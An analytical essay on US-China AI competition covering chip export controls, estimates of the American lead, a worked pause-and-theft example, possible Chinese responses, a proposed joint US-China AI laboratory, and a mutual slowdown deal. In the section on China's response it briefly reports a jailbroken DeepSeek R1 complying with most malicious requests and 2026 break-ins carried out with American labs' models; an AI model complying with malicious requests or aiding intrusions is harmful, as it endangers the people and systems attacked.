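The controls have left China with far fewer chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of ten, and Kahl's figures imply about seven.

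The gap between the two countries' models has not grown to match. In January 2025, Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In December 2026, the best Chinese model is about three or four months behind in broad capability. These estimates show no sign that almost two more years of controls have widened the gap, though they use different methods and so don't prove that it has shrunk.

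Parrack's figures make this more puzzling. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. At that speed, the American lab would do in 6.3 months what takes the Chinese lab a year, so its lead should grow by almost six months every year. Either its speed advantage has been much smaller, or Chinese developers have made up the difference by getting chips and ideas from elsewhere.

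Anthropic favors the second explanation, citing distillation, smuggling and the use of data centers outside China. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. If these channels matter as much as Anthropic believes, better enforcement could widen the gap. But Chinese labs also learn from published research, which enforcement cannot prevent.

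The US government has also weakened its own controls. In August 2025 it reopened some chip sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, as Bauerle Danzman (2026) describes in *A Strategy of Extraction*. The case for a protected lead depends on Washington keeping its controls in place for years, and its record so far is poor. The November 2026 rule against remote use of American chips is too new to have had much effect.

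Lifting the controls would probably not end China's push to make its own chips, even though the controls made that push more urgent. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Beijing intended to make customers keep using Huawei chips even when Nvidia's were available.

Chip controls also don't stop a thief from copying a finished model. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that it bars majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models anywhere in the world. But Parrack writes that the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets. Better secrecy would help, but it would also make it harder for Beijing to see that American labs had slowed down.

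### A six-month lead and a three-month pause

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both develop AI at the same speed. American labs then stop improving their models for three months and work only on safety. China continues, so the American lead falls to three months.

Now suppose that China steals enough to halve the lead. The table shows how much the timing matters.

| What happens | Lead at the start | Lead after the pause and any theft |
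|---|---|---|
| Pause, no theft | 6 months | 3 months |
| Theft, then pause | 6 months | None |
| Pause, then theft | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Theft, then pause, with a longer lead | 12 months | 3 months |

If nobody notices a theft before the pause, American officials will expect to restart three months ahead but find that China has caught up. The current lead is smaller than the one in the example, and a three-month pause would use up nearly all of it even without a theft. A twelve-month lead could survive both the pause and a theft, which is a good argument for Anthropic's target if the United States can reach it.

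The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because China would have fewer American ideas to borrow during the pause. With the numbers from Gan's leader-and-follower model, a three-month pause shortens the lead by roughly two and a half months.

Labs could also slow down without stopping completely. Parrack proposes that they limit the computing power they use for research while continuing to serve customers. An American lab with 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with about 29 percent of its own computing power. It could keep its lead and use much of the rest for safety and security, as long as its secrets didn't leak and its American competitors slowed down too.

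Parrack adds that haste can cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A steadier pace might add little time overall, though this depends on whether it would have prevented those failures.

These calculations weaken the objection in Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A three-month halt could well be a gift to China if the American lead is three months and leaky, but slowing American research to the pace of Chinese labs would not be.

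### Whether the leader would use the time

American companies once had a longer lead over China than they do now, and they did not use it to slow down. They were probably more than six months ahead when DeepSeek released V3. Altman says OpenAI has slowed its development before, but the American labs mostly raced one another during that period.

Amodei says a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn much more from the models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His explanation is plausible, but it means the industry's past behavior is no evidence that a leader will use its time well.

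Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, is better evidence. By limiting access, the company let selected organizations fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had been about to release an equally capable model for anyone to download, the defenders would have had much less time. Anthropic's lead made a real safety benefit possible, although the company only restricted access to Mythos and did not slow work on its next model.

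In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race. But smaller-scale research continues, and the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

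Amodei admits that staying ahead can also speed up the whole industry, but he argues that a leading company has more power to pull its competitors toward safer practices. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place, without pushing the frontier forward.

### How China might respond

Amodei's plan assumes, among other things, that Chinese labs would keep going while American labs slowed down, and that they would take risks that American companies are "carefully preventing." There is some evidence for the second assumption. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. But the Hugging Face attack and several other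 break-ins of 2026 came from American labs' own models.

The most doubtful assumption is that Beijing will cooperate on safety while Washington tries to hold it back. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony." The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China but openly wanted to widen the American lead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* also criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma.

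China could take action against an American lead in AI. Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, and officials in Beijing can make the same argument about an American lead. Bauschard points out that if the American advantage became huge, they could think they had one last chance to act before it was permanent. They might steal models, sabotage data centers or move against Taiwan. They might also build more nuclear weapons, so that even an AI-assisted American attack couldn't destroy them all.

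Whether Beijing would go to war depends on how likely it thinks domination is. Suppose it rates permanent domination at −100 and a war that stops the American program at −80. It would then choose war only if it thought domination was more than 80 percent likely. Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that a lead of a few months is unlikely to provoke one. But a lead that American officials describe as growing and permanent would bring Beijing closer to that threshold.

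The United States faced a similar choice in 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before it could produce a bomb, and decided against it. China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the officials' restraint is somewhat encouraging. However, the United States was much stronger than China, and a Chinese bomb did not threaten it with permanent domination.

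### A laboratory run by both countries

To avoid a race that might end in domination or war, the United States and China could try to get powerful AI at the same time. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reject disarmament as a way of doing this. They argue that a country giving up advanced AI would also lose new medicines and economic growth, whereas giving up missiles frees money for things like hospitals.

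The owner of an AI model gives up almost nothing by sharing it, because software can run in two places at once. But either country could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose building the best model in a joint laboratory, where both countries can see it. As long as that laboratory stays ahead of all others, each government knows it has the best AI available.

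They imagine a merger between leading American and Chinese labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI funding into it, and it would offer the highest pay and the most computing power in the world. In an earlier article, Goldstein and Salib suggested that an American and a Chinese chief executive should run it together, with each country having equal control and an equal share of the tax revenue.

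The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would also split the computing power used to run the finished models (inference compute) about equally. Otherwise, a country with 10,000 times as many chips could run 10,000 times as many copies of its model and dominate anyway.

A government's reason to join depends on its chance of winning a race. Suppose it values dominance at 10, a continued balance of power at 6 and being dominated at −10. If *p* is its chance of winning, racing is worth

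10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Racing has an expected value of zero for two evenly matched countries, so both would prefer the joint laboratory. But a country with more than an 80 percent chance of winning would rather race. If the race also has a 10 percent chance of ending in a loss of control that is as bad as being dominated, the cutoff rises to 89 percent.

The two proposals therefore undermine each other. The more effective chip controls are, the less reason the United States has to join a shared laboratory. Dividing computing power equally makes this conflict worse. If the United States has nine times as much as China and the two countries split all of it, the United States would have to hand over about 44 percent of its own.

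### Objections to the joint laboratory

Either government could secretly run its own program alongside the shared one. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful models need huge, conspicuous data centers, and that inspectors would only have to rule out a program better than the joint one. They cite New START, under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces. But those inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. And unlike a secret missile program, a secret AI program could start from everything the joint laboratory knew, so a single private discovery might put it ahead.

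The joint laboratory would remove one reason for theft, because both governments would already have its best model. Goldstein and Salib even welcome leaks between the two groups of researchers, since shared ideas help both sides advance together. But if the partnership failed, Chinese researchers would go home with the knowledge that American chip controls and secrecy rules are meant to protect, and Washington couldn't take it back. Since the United States is ahead, it would lose more than China from a short-lived partnership.

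Equal control could lead to deadlock, especially over whether a new model was too dangerous to use. Separate versions would let each country avoid some arguments about values and censorship, but they would not settle who decides on the next training run. If both chief executives had to approve each run, a deadlock would block the next one. That might be good for safety, but it would also let private labs overtake the joint one during a long dispute.

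Concentrating so much power in two governments is also dangerous. Other countries would depend on them, and each government could use its version against its own citizens. Anthropic fears that powerful AI would let the Chinese Communist Party automate surveillance and repression, and a version adapted to China's "political context" could be used for that. Goldstein and Salib can reply that two powers with equal AI are less dangerous to the world than one with a monopoly. That is a good reply to fears of conquest, but it does little to address repression within China.

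Finally, the best companies have little reason to join. Anthropic's investors would give up large private returns for a share in a government project. High pay might attract researchers, but China now restricts foreign travel by many of its best ones. Washington could buy a company or force it to take part, but that would be very expensive and very difficult politically.

A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would also leave Anthropic, Google and Moonshot outside. The proposal works only if the joint laboratory remains the best in the world, so it would have to race them all. Goldstein and Salib expect government money and favorable regulation to keep it ahead. Its lead might reduce the two governments' fear of each other, but the laboratory would still have a reason to cut safety testing whenever a private competitor came close. To remove that pressure, the governments would also have to limit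 how fast the other labs advance.

### What a shared fusion reactor can teach

The United States and China already work together on ITER, a large experimental reactor in southern France meant to show that nuclear fusion can produce useful energy. The project grew out of the 1985 Geneva summit, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to promote cooperation on fusion. The United States, China, the European Union, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea signed the present agreement in 2006. The members build different parts of the machine, and all can use the results.

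ITER shows that rivals can share expensive research for decades. Russia stayed in the project after its invasion of Ukraine, and the United States rejoined in 2003 after several years away. But the project has been very slow. The members first hoped to start the reactor in 2016, and a schedule proposed in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034.

A delay like that would ruin a joint AI laboratory, which has to stay ahead of every other lab to reassure anyone. Fusion is also much easier to cooperate on, because the first country to build a working power station could not use it to disarm the rest. China and the United States both have their own fusion programs, and neither treats the other's as a betrayal of ITER. But a separate superintelligence program would probably destroy the AI partnership as soon as the other side discovered it.

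### From a shared laboratory to a shared slowdown

Goldstein and Salib have since turned to a less ambitious deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), they argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to encourage a mutual agreement by threatening "throttling" if China refuses. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* had already urged the two governments to use their official talks in September to discuss a slowdown.

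This brings Goldstein and Salib closer to Amodei, who also wants an agreement with China and is willing to use American advantages to get it. They still disagree about where a slowdown should leave the two countries. If both slow down equally, the United States keeps its lead. Amodei wants that outcome, but Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse it. To get China's agreement, Washington might have to let the gap narrow, for instance by allowing Chinese labs to catch up before both sides stop at an agreed level. American officials would then have to give up the lead that Anthropic thinks makes negotiation possible.
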